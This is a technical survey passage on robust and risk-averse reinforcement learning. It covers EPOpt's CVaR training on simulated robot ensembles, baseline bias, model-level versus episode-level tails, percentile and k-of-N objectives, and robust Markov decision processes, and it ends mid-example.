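The algorithm doesn't quite match its stated objective. The objective averages return over the models with the lowest expected return, but step 3 ranks single episodes, whose returns also vary by chance. The ranking also uses discounted returns, whereas the published results are undiscounted. With γ = 0.99, the second half of a 1,000-step episode carries less than 1 per cent of the total discount weight, so a hopper that falls at step 500 would rank almost as high as one that stays upright to the end.

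Step 5 works with any policy-gradient method that learns from a batch of episodes. Rajeswaran and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2015. A small change in a network's weights can greatly alter its behaviour, so TRPO limits the change in behaviour directly. It measures the difference between the old and new action probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. Rajeswaran and colleagues capped this divergence at 0.01 per update. For a single torque with normally distributed noise of constant size, the cap lets the average torque move by up to about 0.14 standard deviations. In a comparison at α = 1, TRPO learned much better than REINFORCE.

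TRPO estimates the divergence between the old and new policies from the states in its batch. EPOpt gives it only the worst episodes, so the limit on divergence presumably applies only to states that occur in those episodes. The policy's behaviour in states that occur only in the discarded episodes could change by more than the limit.

### Why training starts with the average

Using a low α from the first iteration made learning unstable. Rajeswaran and colleagues explain that policy-gradient methods make good episodes more probable and poor ones less probable, and that keeping only the poor ones shifts the emphasis to avoiding poor episodes. This may restrict the exploration that a new policy needs to find good episodes.

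For example, nearly all of an untrained hopper's 240 episodes end in an early fall, but a few may include two or three hops by luck. The ordinary policy gradient would make those hops more probable. At α = 0.1, step 4 discards them and leaves only the 24 worst falls for the update. The policy can learn from these which falls are worse than others, but they contain no examples of hopping.

EPOpt therefore starts with α = 1, which is plain domain randomisation, and switches to the desired α later. When Rajeswaran and colleagues compared values of α, they used α = 1 for the first 100 iterations and the chosen value for the last 100. The second phase thus fine-tunes a policy that already works on average, and it may find only improvements close to that policy.

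### A baseline fitted to the tail

Rajeswaran and colleagues cite Tamar and colleagues as showing that the CVaR gradient needs a baseline, but they use a value function rather than VaR. The value function uses features of the state and the time step to predict the remaining rewards, and they fit it only to the tail episodes. At the start of an episode, its prediction is roughly the average return in the tail, which is CVaR.

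In the example of ten equally likely returns with α = 0.3, the tail contains 10, 20 and 30, so VaR is 30 and CVaR is 20. The two baselines give these weights on the scores of the tail episodes:

| Return | Weight with VaR (30) as baseline | Weight with the tail mean (20) as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −20 | −10 |
| 20 | −10 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | +10 |

Using the tail mean makes every weight 10 too high. The update still makes the worst episode less likely, but it doesn't affect the second and makes the third more likely.

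The bias that a constant baseline b adds to Tamar and colleagues' gradient can also be written in terms of the mean score in the tail, by splitting R − b into (R − VaR) + (VaR − b):

E[ (R − b) × score | tail ] = ∇CVaR + (VaR − b) × E[ score | tail ].

The last term is the bias. The mean score in the tail is the direction that makes the tail episodes, taken together, more probable. Because CVaR never exceeds VaR, the bias from a tail-mean baseline can only push the policy in that direction. The bias vanishes if all the tail episodes have the same return, since VaR and CVaR are then equal.

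Using the tail mean as the baseline can reverse an update. Suppose that raising θ makes all three bad episodes more likely, with scores of 1, 1 and 2 for the returns 10, 20 and 30. The correct gradient is (−20 − 10 + 0)/3 = −10, so θ should fall. The tail-mean baseline gives (−10 + 0 + 20)/3, or about +3.3, so θ rises. The difference between the two, 10 times the mean score of 4/3, is the bias. The tail-mean baseline can therefore favour a policy that fails more often if its failures are milder on average.

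In other cases only the size of the gradient is wrong. If the return is normally distributed with mean θ and variance 1, the true CVaR gradient is 1 at every α. With the tail mean as the baseline, the estimated gradient averages about 0.36 at α = 0.5 and 0.17 at α = 0.1. The sign is correct, and TRPO uses the divergence limit to set its step length, so a shorter gradient alone would do little harm.

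EPOpt's actual baseline varies with state and time, so a constant b is a simplification. Partway through an episode, the correct amount to subtract from the remaining rewards is VaR minus the rewards already collected. A function of state and time cannot match this amount exactly, because two hoppers may reach the same state at the same step after collecting different rewards. EPOpt's bias therefore depends on how well the state and time step predict the rewards already collected.

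*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023) both confirm the need for VaR as the baseline, but *Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning in Multiple Environments* (2021) argues for accepting some bias, because VaR is itself an estimate and is noisy when there are few episodes. Its method deliberately cancels the VaR term, so each weight is the outcome itself, and the paper proves a bound on the resulting bias. This corresponds to b = 0 in the formula above, which makes the bias equal to VaR times the mean score. That bias may be tolerable for outcomes near zero but is likely to be severe for a hopper whose returns run into the thousands.

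Rajeswaran and colleagues trained with a baseline for 100 iterations at α = 1, then switched to α = 0.1 and continued either with or without the baseline. Without it, the average return over the source distribution dropped very quickly. They saw the same effect when the first 100 iterations also ran without a baseline. This agrees with the theory for positive returns. However, they compared a value function fitted to the tail only with no baseline, so the results do not show that it is as good as VaR.

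An implementer who correctly subtracts VaR can still end up subtracting the tail mean if the weights are then centred. The *Natural Policy Gradient Optimization* module in garage, a reinforcement-learning library, has an option that rescales the weights to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the tail episodes are equally long, centring turns the correct weights −20, −10 and 0 into −10, 0 and +10. One remedy is to keep all N episodes, give those outside the tail a weight of zero, and centre over the whole batch. Subtracting a constant from every weight then adds no bias, because the scores of all episodes average to zero.

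The baseline also lags behind the policy. The library that EPOpt's code builds on, rllab, computes each batch's weights with the existing baseline before refitting the baseline to that batch, according to its guide *Implementing New Algorithms (Advanced)*. If EPOpt keeps this order, the first update after the switch to a low α uses a baseline fitted to all episodes, and later updates use one fitted to the previous iteration's worst episodes.

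### Tests on altered robots

The experiments, run in the physics simulator MuJoCo, use the hopper and the half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner with six motorised joints. The half-cheetah's reward has the same form as the hopper's, but its torque penalty is a hundred times as large. Rajeswaran and colleagues varied four parameters of each robot, drawing them from normal distributions with lower and upper limits. The table gives each parameter's mean, standard deviation (in brackets) and limits.

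| Parameter | Hopper | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Torso mass | 6 (1.5), 3 to 9 | 6 (1.5), 3 to 9 |
| Ground friction | 2 (0.25), 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 (0.1), 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Joint damping | 2.5 (1), 1 to 4 | 1.5 (0.5), 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Armature (joint inertia) | 1 (0.25), 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.125 (0.04), 0.05 to 0.2 |

The simplest test changes only the hopper's torso mass, which made the policies trained at a single mass fall over. A policy trained by EPOpt at α = 0.1, with masses drawn from a distribution with mean 6, hopped steadily at masses from 3 to 9 and performed almost as well as the specialised policies. All the test masses lay within two standard deviations of the training mean, so the test does not show how the policy behaves outside its training range. It also does not separate the effect of varying the mass from the effect of training on the worst episodes.

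The next test varies all four parameters and compares three hopper policies: TRPO trained on a single model with the mean parameters, EPOpt at α = 1, and EPOpt at α = 0.1. Rajeswaran and colleagues ran each policy on many combinations of mass and friction, the two parameters that most affected performance. The policy trained at α = 0.1 did well on the widest range of combinations. Because returns in each model vary with the starting posture, they also measured the 10th percentile of returns. For the α = 0.1 policy this was nearly as high as the average, so the starting posture rarely made it fail. They report a similar pattern for the half-cheetah but show it only as a colour map, without the statistics they give for the hopper.

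A real robot will also differ from the simulator in ways that nobody thought to vary. One EPOpt experiment imitated this by fixing the hopper's torso mass at 6 in training and varying only friction, damping and armature. The policy trained at α = 0.1 still worked across a broad range of torso masses, though a narrower one than when mass also varied in training. Perhaps training with different friction and damping puts the hopper in many of the awkward positions that a wrong mass would cause. That explanation would not apply to an error with quite different effects, such as a sensor delay.

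### What the ensemble adds and what the tail adds

Unlike ordinary training, EPOpt trains a policy on many models instead of one and learns from only the worst episodes. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained hopper policies at eight values of α, each for 200 iterations, and tested them on a grid of parameter values. The table gives some of their returns, along with those of a policy trained on a single model.

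| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1710 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1323 |
| Ensemble, α = 1 | 3224 | 1198 | 1354 | 1928 | 3461 |
| Ensemble, α = 0.5 | 3122 | 984 | 1196 | 1969 | 3430 |
| Ensemble, α = 0.2 | 3097 | 1527 | 1833 | 3259 | 3362 |
| Ensemble, α = 0.1 | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 | 3223 | 3286 |
| Ensemble, α = 0.05 | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 | 2841 | 2939 |

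Moving from one model to an ensemble raises the mean from 1710 to 3224 and the 10th percentile from 414 to 1354. Training on the worst tenth of episodes then lowers the mean by 5 per cent, to 3063, but more than doubles the 10th percentile, to 2848. The ensemble accounts for about two fifths of the total rise in the 10th percentile, and training on the worst episodes accounts for the rest.

That split depends on the percentile. At the 5th percentile, the ensemble adds 846 to the return and training on the tail adds only 420. This is probably because hopper returns form two groups, those from episodes in which the robot stays up and those from episodes in which it falls. Rajeswaran and colleagues put the return of a hopper that moves forward for a whole episode without falling at roughly 2,500 or more. By that standard, the percentiles imply that the single-model policy fails in 50 to 75 per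 cent of the tests, the ensemble policy at α = 1 in 25 to 50 per cent, and the ensemble policy at α = 0.1 in 5 to 10 per cent. Falls therefore become much rarer, but those that remain still bring low returns.

The same calculation makes the step from α = 0.2 to α = 0.1 look less dramatic. The 10th percentile jumps from 1833 to 2848, but this could happen if the share of failures dropped from just above 10 per cent to just below it. (The percentages describe the test grid. If the grid is evenly spaced, extreme robots count for more in it than they do under the source distribution.)

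A smaller α did not always help. At α = 0.5, the 5th and 10th percentiles were both lower than at α = 1. At α = 0.05, the mean and the 10th percentile were lower than at α = 0.1, and the 5th percentile was only 44 points higher. Each update at α = 0.05 uses 12 episodes, which may make it too noisy. The irregularities may also come from chance differences between training runs.

The published results cannot settle this, because Rajeswaran and colleagues do not state how many random seeds they used. A seed fixes the random numbers in a training run, including the initial network weights, and the same algorithm can produce quite different policies from different seeds. The standard deviations they report describe how returns vary across the test grid, not between training runs. The large differences between the single model, α = 1 and α = 0.1 are plausible, especially as several neighbouring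 values of α support the trend. Small differences, such as the 34 points in mean return between α = 0.1 and α = 0.2, mean little. In an independent test on another task, balancing a ball on a plate, Treede's *Learning Robust Control Policies from Simulations with Perturbed Parameters* found EPOpt cautious and weaker than expected.

### Learning the source distribution from the target

A robust policy is of little use if the target lies far outside the source distribution, so EPOpt's second part uses episodes from the target to correct the distribution. In each round, EPOpt trains a robust policy on the current source distribution, runs that policy in the target, and updates the distribution with the recorded episodes.

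The update follows Bayes' rule. The current source distribution is the prior, the belief about the parameters before the new data. For a candidate parameter set p, the likelihood of a recorded episode is the product of the probabilities of its transitions:

L(p) = P(s₁ | s₀, a₀, p) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁, p) × …

The new belief in p is proportional to L(p) times its prior probability. The method requires some randomness in the simulator, because if every action had exactly one outcome, a slightly wrong simulator would assign probability zero to the recorded transition. Rajeswaran and colleagues use the simulator's transition noise, which also represents sensor errors.

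Because the likelihood multiplies over time steps, one episode can carry a lot of information. If each recorded transition is 1 per cent more probable with a torso mass of 8 than with a mass of 6, then after 1,000 steps the mass of 8 is about 21,000 times as likely. The same multiplication makes the method sensitive to a wrong noise model. If the noise is set too low, the estimated distribution over simulator parameters narrows too soon.

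Nobody can evaluate the rule for every possible parameter set, so the program draws a limited number of candidates from a sampling distribution. It gives each candidate the weight

w(p) = L(p) × prior(p) / sampling(p).

The division is the same importance-sampling correction as before, applied to candidates instead of episodes. If the candidates are drawn from the prior, the last two factors cancel and the weight is just the likelihood.

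As an example, suppose that only the torso mass varies. Its prior is normal with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, and uniform sampling produces candidates of 5, 7 and 9. Relative to its peak, the prior density at these masses is 0.80, 0.80 and 0.135. If the relative likelihoods of the recorded episode at these masses are 1, 10 and 200, multiplying the two gives weights of 0.8, 8 and 27, which normalise to 0.02, 0.22 and 0.75. The weighted mean is about 8.5 and the weighted standard deviation about 1, and these define the normal distribution for the next round. Sampling from the prior would have worked badly here, because fewer than 5 per cent of its draws exceed 8.5.

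Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the method on a hopper whose mass and friction lay far from the centre of the initial source distribution, so they used uniform sampling. They collected one episode from the target in each round, and after ten rounds the distribution closely matched the true parameters. Five target episodes were enough for a policy with a return above 2,500, and 11 for what they call a good policy. They estimate that TRPO would need more than 20,000 episodes to perform as well if it started from random weights and learned only in the target.

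That comparison counts only episodes in the target. EPOpt also trains in the simulator in every round, and a single training run at the settings of the other experiments takes 36,000 to 48,000 simulated episodes. Needing fewer target episodes helps an engineer whose robot is slow and fragile, but the figures do not show that EPOpt needs less computing. The target in this test was also a MuJoCo hopper that differed only in the two parameters being estimated, so one candidate could match it exactly. No simulated robot would exactly match a physical one, so the update would favour whichever candidate best reproduced the recorded movements, and that candidate may behave differently from the physical robot once the policy changes.

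The main practical obstacle is the number of parameters. Rajeswaran and colleagues acknowledge that sampling becomes computationally intensive as more parameters vary. Trying every combination of ten values per parameter takes 100 candidates for two parameters, 10,000 for four and ten billion for ten. Each candidate needs its own likelihood calculation over the recorded episode, so four parameters and 1,000 steps require ten million transition evaluations per target episode. Random sampling does not need a full grid, but it still has to place some candidates near the true values. Sampling from the prior is fast and reliable if the prior gives those values a reasonable probability. If the engineer's first guess was poor and the prior gives them too little, the program has to search the whole parameter space, and the amount of computation rises most steeply.

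## Worst models or worst episodes: what the tail is taken over

The mismatch between EPOpt's stated objective, which ranks models, and its algorithm, which ranks episodes, matters because the two rankings can favour different policies.

Let m be a model drawn from the source distribution, R the return of one episode in that model, and J(m) = E[R | m] the policy's expected return there.

- Model-level CVaR is the CVaR of J(m). It averages over luck within each model first, and then over the worst fraction α of models.
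- Episode-level CVaR is the CVaR of R. It pools episodes from all models and averages over the worst fraction α of episodes, whichever models they came from.

EPOpt runs one episode per model, so its only estimate of J(m) is that episode's return. The returns it sorts are a sample from the pooled distribution, and the average of their tail approaches episode-level CVaR as the batch grows. Rajeswaran and colleagues say only that the algorithm approximately optimises their objective. The approximation is good if returns vary little between episodes of the same model. This was roughly true of their finished hopper policy, which rarely fell because of an unlucky starting posture, but is unlikely to hold early in training.

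### Two policies that change places

Episode-level CVaR can never exceed model-level CVaR. The proof uses the dual formula, which gives CVaR as the lowest mean under any permitted reweighting. Take the reweighting of models that yields model-level CVaR, with density ratio w(m), and give every episode the ratio of its model. These ratios still lie between 0 and 1/α and still average to one, so the dual permits them for episodes too. The mean they produce is

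E[w(m) R] = E[w(m) E[R | m]] = E[w(m) J(m)],

which is model-level CVaR. Episode-level CVaR is the minimum over all permitted reweightings of episodes, and this is one of them, so it cannot be larger. It is usually smaller, because an adversary who reweights episodes can also pick out the unlucky ones in a good model. The two are equal if returns do not vary within a model, and also at α = 1, where both are the ordinary mean.

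The gap can be large enough to reverse a choice. Suppose there are ten equally likely models. Policy A returns 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, in every model. Policy B always returns 80 in nine of the models and always returns 20 in the tenth. At α = 0.1:

| Policy | Mean | Model-level CVaR | Episode-level CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | **90** | 0 |
| B | 74 | 20 | **20** |

Policy A has an expected return of 90 in every model, so its worst-model return is also 90, but the worst tenth of its episodes are all failures. For policy B, the worst tenth of episodes are exactly those from the tenth model.

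Model-level CVaR suits an engineer who does not know which model the robot matches but will run the policy on it many times. With policy A, the average return settles near 90 whichever model it is. With policy B, there is one chance in ten that every run on this robot returns 20. Episode-level CVaR suits a user who gets one attempt and dislikes bad luck as much as a bad model. For that user, A has a 10 per cent chance of returning 0, while B never returns less than 20. Averaging over many runs also requires the robot to survive its failures, which it would not do if a return of 0 meant a fall that wrecked it.

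*Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) applies a model-level criterion to stocking relief supplies during a slow-onset disaster. The criterion guards against wrong parameters but takes the expectation over chance events. This seems reasonable if an agency restocks many times.

### The price of ranking models

To estimate model-level CVaR, a program has to run several episodes in each model, average them, and rank the models by these averages. If M is the number of episodes per model, M = 1 gives episode-level CVaR and a very large M gives model-level CVaR. With policy A, and enough models for sampling error to be negligible, the estimate at α = 0.1 depends on M as follows:

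| Episodes per model | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated CVaR of policy A | 0 | 45 | 62 | 71.5 | 84.5 | 90 |

Policy B scores 20 throughout, so two episodes per model are enough to rank the policies correctly here. The estimate for A is still 18.5 too low with ten episodes per model. Some models look bad only because their episodes were unlucky, and the sorting puts those models in the tail.

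The bias shrinks faster when the models really differ. Suppose J(m) is normally distributed across models with a standard deviation of 20, and returns within each model are normal with a standard deviation of 20 as well. The averages then have a standard deviation of √(400 + 400/M), and CVaR at α = 0.1 lies 1.755 standard deviations below the mean. The correct distance is 35.1. One episode per model gives 49.6, five give 38.5 and ten give 36.8, so the bias falls roughly as 1/M. For policy A, whose models are all alike, it falls only as 1/√M. (Sampling too few models causes an error in the other direction. The estimated threshold fits the sample, so the estimated CVaR is too high on average.)

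If EPOpt ran ten episodes per model, its batch of 240 episodes would cover only 24 models, leaving two or three in the tail at α = 0.1. Keeping 24 models in the tail would take 2,400 episodes per update, or 480,000 over 200 iterations.

### Percentile optimisation

The model-level objective descends from work on small decision problems with parameters estimated from data. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, look for the policy with the highest guarantee y:

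maximise y, subject to P( J(m) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability is over models. The policy has to reach y in all but a fraction α of them, so y is the VaR of J(m), in the upper-quantile version. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) gives a practical reason to want such a number. If the guarantee is too low, the people responsible can collect more data or choose another strategy before they deploy anything.

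Delage and Mannor showed that the difficulty depends on the form of the uncertainty. For general uncertainty about rewards or transitions, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and probably none exists. Chen and Bowling add that the problem is NP-hard even for a short fixed horizon.

One tractable case has known transitions and normally distributed rewards. Any policy then visits each state and action with a known discounted frequency u, and its expected return is the sum of u times the reward. A weighted sum of jointly normal rewards is itself normal, so the guarantee is

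y = u·μ − k √(uᵀΣu),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the rewards, and k is 1.28 at α = 0.1. The first term is linear in u and the square root is convex. The frequencies also obey linear constraints, which makes this a second-order cone program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. Replacing 1.28 by 1.755 gives CVaR, so in this case the two criteria differ only in how heavily they penalise uncertainty.

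When the transitions are uncertain, Delage and Mannor model the uncertainty with independent Dirichlet distributions, the usual choice for probabilities estimated from counts, and optimise an approximation of the expected return. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the error as O(1/√(αN)), where N measures the amount of data, so with enough data, optimising the mean comes close to achieving the best percentile. The approximation is non-convex, but global search finds useful solutions in practice.

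The percentile criterion has the same weakness as VaR, because policy B's guarantee is 80 however low its return in the tenth model. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, object to this and add that the criterion does not account for average performance. They also say that the usual approximations, which guard against every model in a statistical confidence region, are often far too conservative because these regions are very large.

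### The k-of-N game

Chen and Bowling kept the uncertainty general and changed the objective. Under their k-of-N objective, a policy's score is the average of the k lowest of its expected returns on N drawn models. The expected score is a weighted average of the policy's expected return over all percentiles of models. The weight on a percentile is N/k times the probability that fewer than k of the other N − 1 models are worse than the model at that percentile.

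With k = 1 and N = 5, a model at the 10th percentile gets 3.3 times its ordinary weight, and a model at the 30th gets 1.2 times. With k = 10 and N = 50, the same two models get about 4.9 and 0.2 times. Exact CVaR at α = 0.2 would give them 5 and 0 times. The k-of-N objective approaches CVaR as N grows with k/N fixed.

Chen and Bowling treat training as a game. Chance draws N models, an adversary selects the k in which the present policy does worst, and chance picks one of these. The policy acts without being told which model was picked. In each round, the algorithm evaluates the policy on N fresh models, finds the worst k, and updates the policy by counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from computer poker that shifts probability towards actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. They prove that, with high probability, the algorithm comes within any chosen error of the best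 policy in time polynomial in the number of decision points.

A second theorem extends the result to any objective whose weights never increase from lower to higher percentiles and change smoothly apart from a limited number of jumps. The mean and CVaR meet this condition, but the percentile criterion does not because it puts all its weight on one percentile and none on those below. Chen and Bowling conjecture that some form of this condition is also necessary.

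The number of decision points makes the problem hard. If transitions are uncertain, past transitions give information about the model, so the best policy has to depend on them. A problem with 9 states and 3 actions has 6,813 possible histories over three steps but about 71 trillion over ten, so the running time is polynomial only for a fixed horizon. The problem remains hard for memoryless policies. Lobo and colleagues note that finding the best one is NP-hard even for the plain average over models, because the same policy has to be used for all of them. EPOpt trains memoryless policies by gradient ascent, which guarantees at most a local optimum.

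Chen and Bowling tested the method on a simulated diabetic patient who chooses an insulin dose at each of three daily meals. The models differ in sensitivity to insulin, among other things. On more than 10,000 sampled models, the 10-of-50 policy did slightly better than the 1-of-5 policy in the worst fifth and worse elsewhere, as expected from their weights. The policy optimal for the average model did poorly, and the policy optimised for average return over models did better than it almost everywhere.

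The average model can misstate a policy's average return because averaging transition probabilities is different from averaging returns. Suppose an action either always works or never works, with equal probability, and the policy may try it twice. The policy has a 50 per cent chance of success, but it would have a 75 per cent chance in the average model, where each attempt works half the time.

### CVaR over tasks, where any baseline works

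Meta-reinforcement learning trains a policy that adapts to a new task by using the history of its actions and rewards. If each task is a model, the natural robust objective is model-level CVaR, which *Train Hard, Fight Easy* optimises. Its main theorem removes the baseline problem that affects EPOpt.

Write D(m) for the probability density of models. Model-level CVaR is

(1/α) ∫ D(m) J(m) dm, over the models in the tail.

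When θ changes, some models enter the tail and others leave it. All of these have expected returns at the threshold, and their total probabilities cancel, so they contribute nothing to the gradient. What remains is

∇CVaR = (1/α) ∫ D(m) ∇J(m) dm, over the same models.

Each ∇J(m) is an ordinary policy gradient within one model. It includes both good and bad episodes, so the scores average to zero and any constant baseline leaves the gradient unbiased. The policy has no effect on how likely a given model is, such as one with a heavy torso, whereas in the episode-level problem it changes the probabilities of the outcomes being ranked.

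This requires the program to keep every episode from a selected model, including those with high returns. The paper's first algorithm, CVaR-ML, does so, and allows M trials per task for the ranking. The experiments use M = 1, however. A trial then counts as bad partly because it was unlucky, and the theorem no longer strictly applies. (A trial there consists of two episodes in most of the experiments, but the policy learns from one to the next, so they are not independent.)

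CVaR-ML failed to learn in all the half-cheetah environments. With varying body mass, its average return over the worst 5 per cent of 1,000 test tasks was 38, compared with 1072 for VariBAD, the ordinary meta-learning method it builds on. The paper suggests that discarding most of each batch may be the cause. Sorting by returns that partly reflect luck may also have contributed.

The paper's second algorithm, RoML, samples harder tasks and trains on every episode it collects. If it could sample exactly the tail, the variance of the gradient estimate would fall by at least a factor of α. RoML scored 1259 on the same half-cheetah test. Over 30 random seeds, it raised CVaR in all 18 comparisons with the base methods VariBAD and PEARL. Several gains were too small to matter, for example from 1140 to 1141, but the consistency is good evidence that RoML helps. The average return also rose slightly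 in 5 of the 18 comparisons, so training on hard tasks does not always lower average performance.

### Mixtures of mean and tail

Model-level CVaR ignores every model above the threshold. Lobo and colleagues therefore study a soft-robust objective:

(1 − λ) × mean of J(m) + λ × CVaR of J(m),

with λ between 0 and 1. They show that this is again a minimum over reweightings, but with a lower limit as well as an upper one. No model's density ratio may fall below 1 − λ or rise above 1 − λ + λ/α. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 5.5. Policy B's bad model gets 5.5 times its ordinary weight and the other nine get half, which gives 0.55 × 20 + 0.45 × 80 = 47, halfway between the mean of 74 and the CVaR of 20.

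Picking the policy that looks best in an estimated model tends to overestimate its real return. Lobo and colleagues also prove that, at λ = 0, the optimal policy's average return over the models is an unbiased forecast of its real return, and that for λ above 0 the real return is on average at least as high as the forecast. In a test with 5 states, 3 actions and 100 recorded transitions, policies planned in the single estimated model consistently returned less than forecast, and averaging over models removed the shortfall. The proof assumes that the real environment is drawn from the prior, so it doesn't apply when an engineer's source distribution leaves out the real robot.

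The result also depends on the model staying fixed for the whole episode. Many earlier methods in effect let it change at every step, which makes planning easier but discards information about the model. Lobo and colleagues give the example of chemotherapy, where a patient's current condition shows something about how that patient responds to treatment.

### Separate settings for ignorance and luck

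Episode-level CVaR applies one level α to both kinds of uncertainty, while model-level CVaR averages over luck. A more general objective takes CVaR at level β over luck within each model, then CVaR at level α over models. Setting β = 1 gives model-level CVaR. By the same argument as before, the general objective is never below the episode-level CVaR at level αβ, because the product of two permitted density ratios is at most 1/(αβ).

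In *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Han, He and Liu (2026) argue for such a separation with the example of a policymaker who wants to raise the income of the poorest 5 per cent but does not know the income distribution. Pooling both uncertainties gives the average income of the bottom 5 per cent as the policymaker perceives it. Separating them gives the average income of the bottom 5 per cent in the worse half of the possible distributions, which is easier to interpret but requires the user to choose two levels. Their learning algorithm applies both measures again at every step, so it no longer assumes one fixed model.

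A driving problem in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) shows why an agent needs to guard against errors in its model as well as bad luck. A short route across three hazardous cells beats a safe detour on average but ends in a crash in about 27 per cent of drives. If the cells are equally dangerous, each causes a crash about one time in ten, and a dataset with five visits to each has a 21 per cent chance of containing no crash at all. A model estimated from such data gives a crash probability of zero, so CVaR under that model provides no reason to avoid the route. The paper instead combines CVaR with a credal set, a set of probability distributions compatible with the data. Its agent avoids the short route before any crash appears in the data, because the danger is unknown, and also after many observations have confirmed the danger.

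Caution due to ignorance of the environment should fade as data accumulate. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes CVaR over the updated belief about transition probabilities, and its limit theorems imply that the resulting error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of observations. Caution about random outcomes need not fade, because a 27 per cent risk of crashing remains even when it is known exactly.

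Other recent methods handle model uncertainty and randomness in separate steps. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) uses an ensemble of learned predictors to tune a safety filter for robots. It first rejects filter settings for which the prediction is too uncertain. It then requires the CVaR of the predicted safety loss to stay below a limit for every member of the ensemble, which combines a worst case over models with CVaR over randomness.

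*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, measures ignorance by how much CVaR differs between members of an ensemble, and luck by the variance within each member's tail. At a tail level of 0.1, policy A would score zero on both measures, because the worst tenth of its episodes are identical failures in every model. The framework also maximises CVaR itself, and only that term would reflect the fact that A fails in one episode in ten.

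## Robust Markov decision processes and distributionally robust reinforcement learning

EPOpt and the percentile methods need a source distribution over models. A robust Markov decision process replaces it with an uncertainty set U, a collection of possible transition kernels with no probabilities attached. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) developed the framework. A policy's score is its expected return under the worst kernel in the set:

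maximise over π: the minimum over P in U of J(π, P).

The uncertainty set usually surrounds a nominal model, which is the engineer's best estimate of the transitions. Rewards can be uncertain too, but most of the literature keeps them fixed because uncertain transitions are harder to handle.

### The robust Bellman equation

Planning in an ordinary Markov decision process rests on the Bellman equation. Let V(s) be the best expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) the best expected return after taking action a there. Then Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the average of V over the next states, and V(s) is the largest Q(s, a). The robust version replaces the average by the worst average in the set:

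A robust Markov decision process allows a set of possible transition distributions, U(s, a), for each state and action, and values each action under the worst distribution in that set:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′),  V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a).

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and p(s′) is the probability that the next state is s′.

Here U(s, a) contains the permitted next-state distributions for that state and action.

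A transition kernel is a table with one row for each state and action. The robust objective takes one minimum over whole tables, but the robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for every row. The two agree if the set of permitted tables is (s, a)-rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of permitted rows, because choosing the worst case for one row then never restricts the choice for another.

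With a rectangular set, the worst-case value is the same whether an imagined adversary chooses again at every visit to a state, as the equation seems to allow, or fixes one transition table for good, as the objective requires. Once the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary decision process whose actions are the rows of the table, and such a process always has an optimal strategy that does not change over time.

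To solve the equation, a program starts with any guess for V, computes the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, their averages under any distribution differ by at most d, and so do their worst-case averages. The equation multiplies these averages by γ, so each repetition multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, 22 repetitions cut the error to less than a tenth of its initial size. Chen and colleagues explain that the solution includes a single deterministic policy that is best from every starting state.

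### What rectangularity costs

Making a hopper's torso heavier changes all of its transitions together. A rectangular uncertainty set lets the transitions in each state vary independently, so it includes physically impossible models in which the torso is heavy at take-off and light on landing.

Suppose a robot earns 100 if it climbs a ramp and then crosses a slippery floor. With a heavy load, it climbs with probability 0.5 and crosses with probability 0.9. With a light load, it climbs with probability 0.9 and crosses with probability 0.5. Its expected return is 45 with either load, but a rectangular adversary can combine the heavy-load climb with the light-load crossing, which lowers the expected return to 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25. If another route is sure to return 35, the robust planner takes it, giving up 10 points of expected return to protect against a combination that neither load can produce.

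A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, lets the rows for different actions in one state depend on each other but keeps different states independent. A randomised policy can then have a better worst case than any deterministic one. For example, if one of two actions returns 10 and the other 0, and the adversary decides which, a fixed choice can always be held to 0, whereas a coin toss returns 5 on average whatever the adversary decides.

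Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, without any such structure, even evaluating the worst case of one given policy is NP-hard. The reason can be seen from the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether true-or-false variables can be set so that every clause in a list holds. A clause such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" holds if at least one of its three parts does.

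A satisfiability problem with three-part clauses can be turned into a process that picks a clause at random and visits one state for each part. At the state for x₁, the episode ends with a return of 0 with probability x₁, and otherwise moves on to the next part. At the state for "not x₂", it ends with a return of 0 with probability 1 − x₂. An episode that gets through all three parts returns 1. The adversary sets each variable between 0 and 1 and has to use the same value wherever that variable occurs. It can force the expected return to 0 exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause, so a fast method of finding the worst case would also solve satisfiability. With a rectangular set, the adversary could make x₁ true in one clause and false in the next, so the worst case would always be 0.

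### One update by hand

Let γ = 0.9, and suppose a hopper can hop or shuffle. Hopping earns a reward of 10. It leads to an upright state with V = 100 with probability 0.9, and to a fallen state with V = 0, the lowest value anywhere, with probability 0.1. The ordinary update gives

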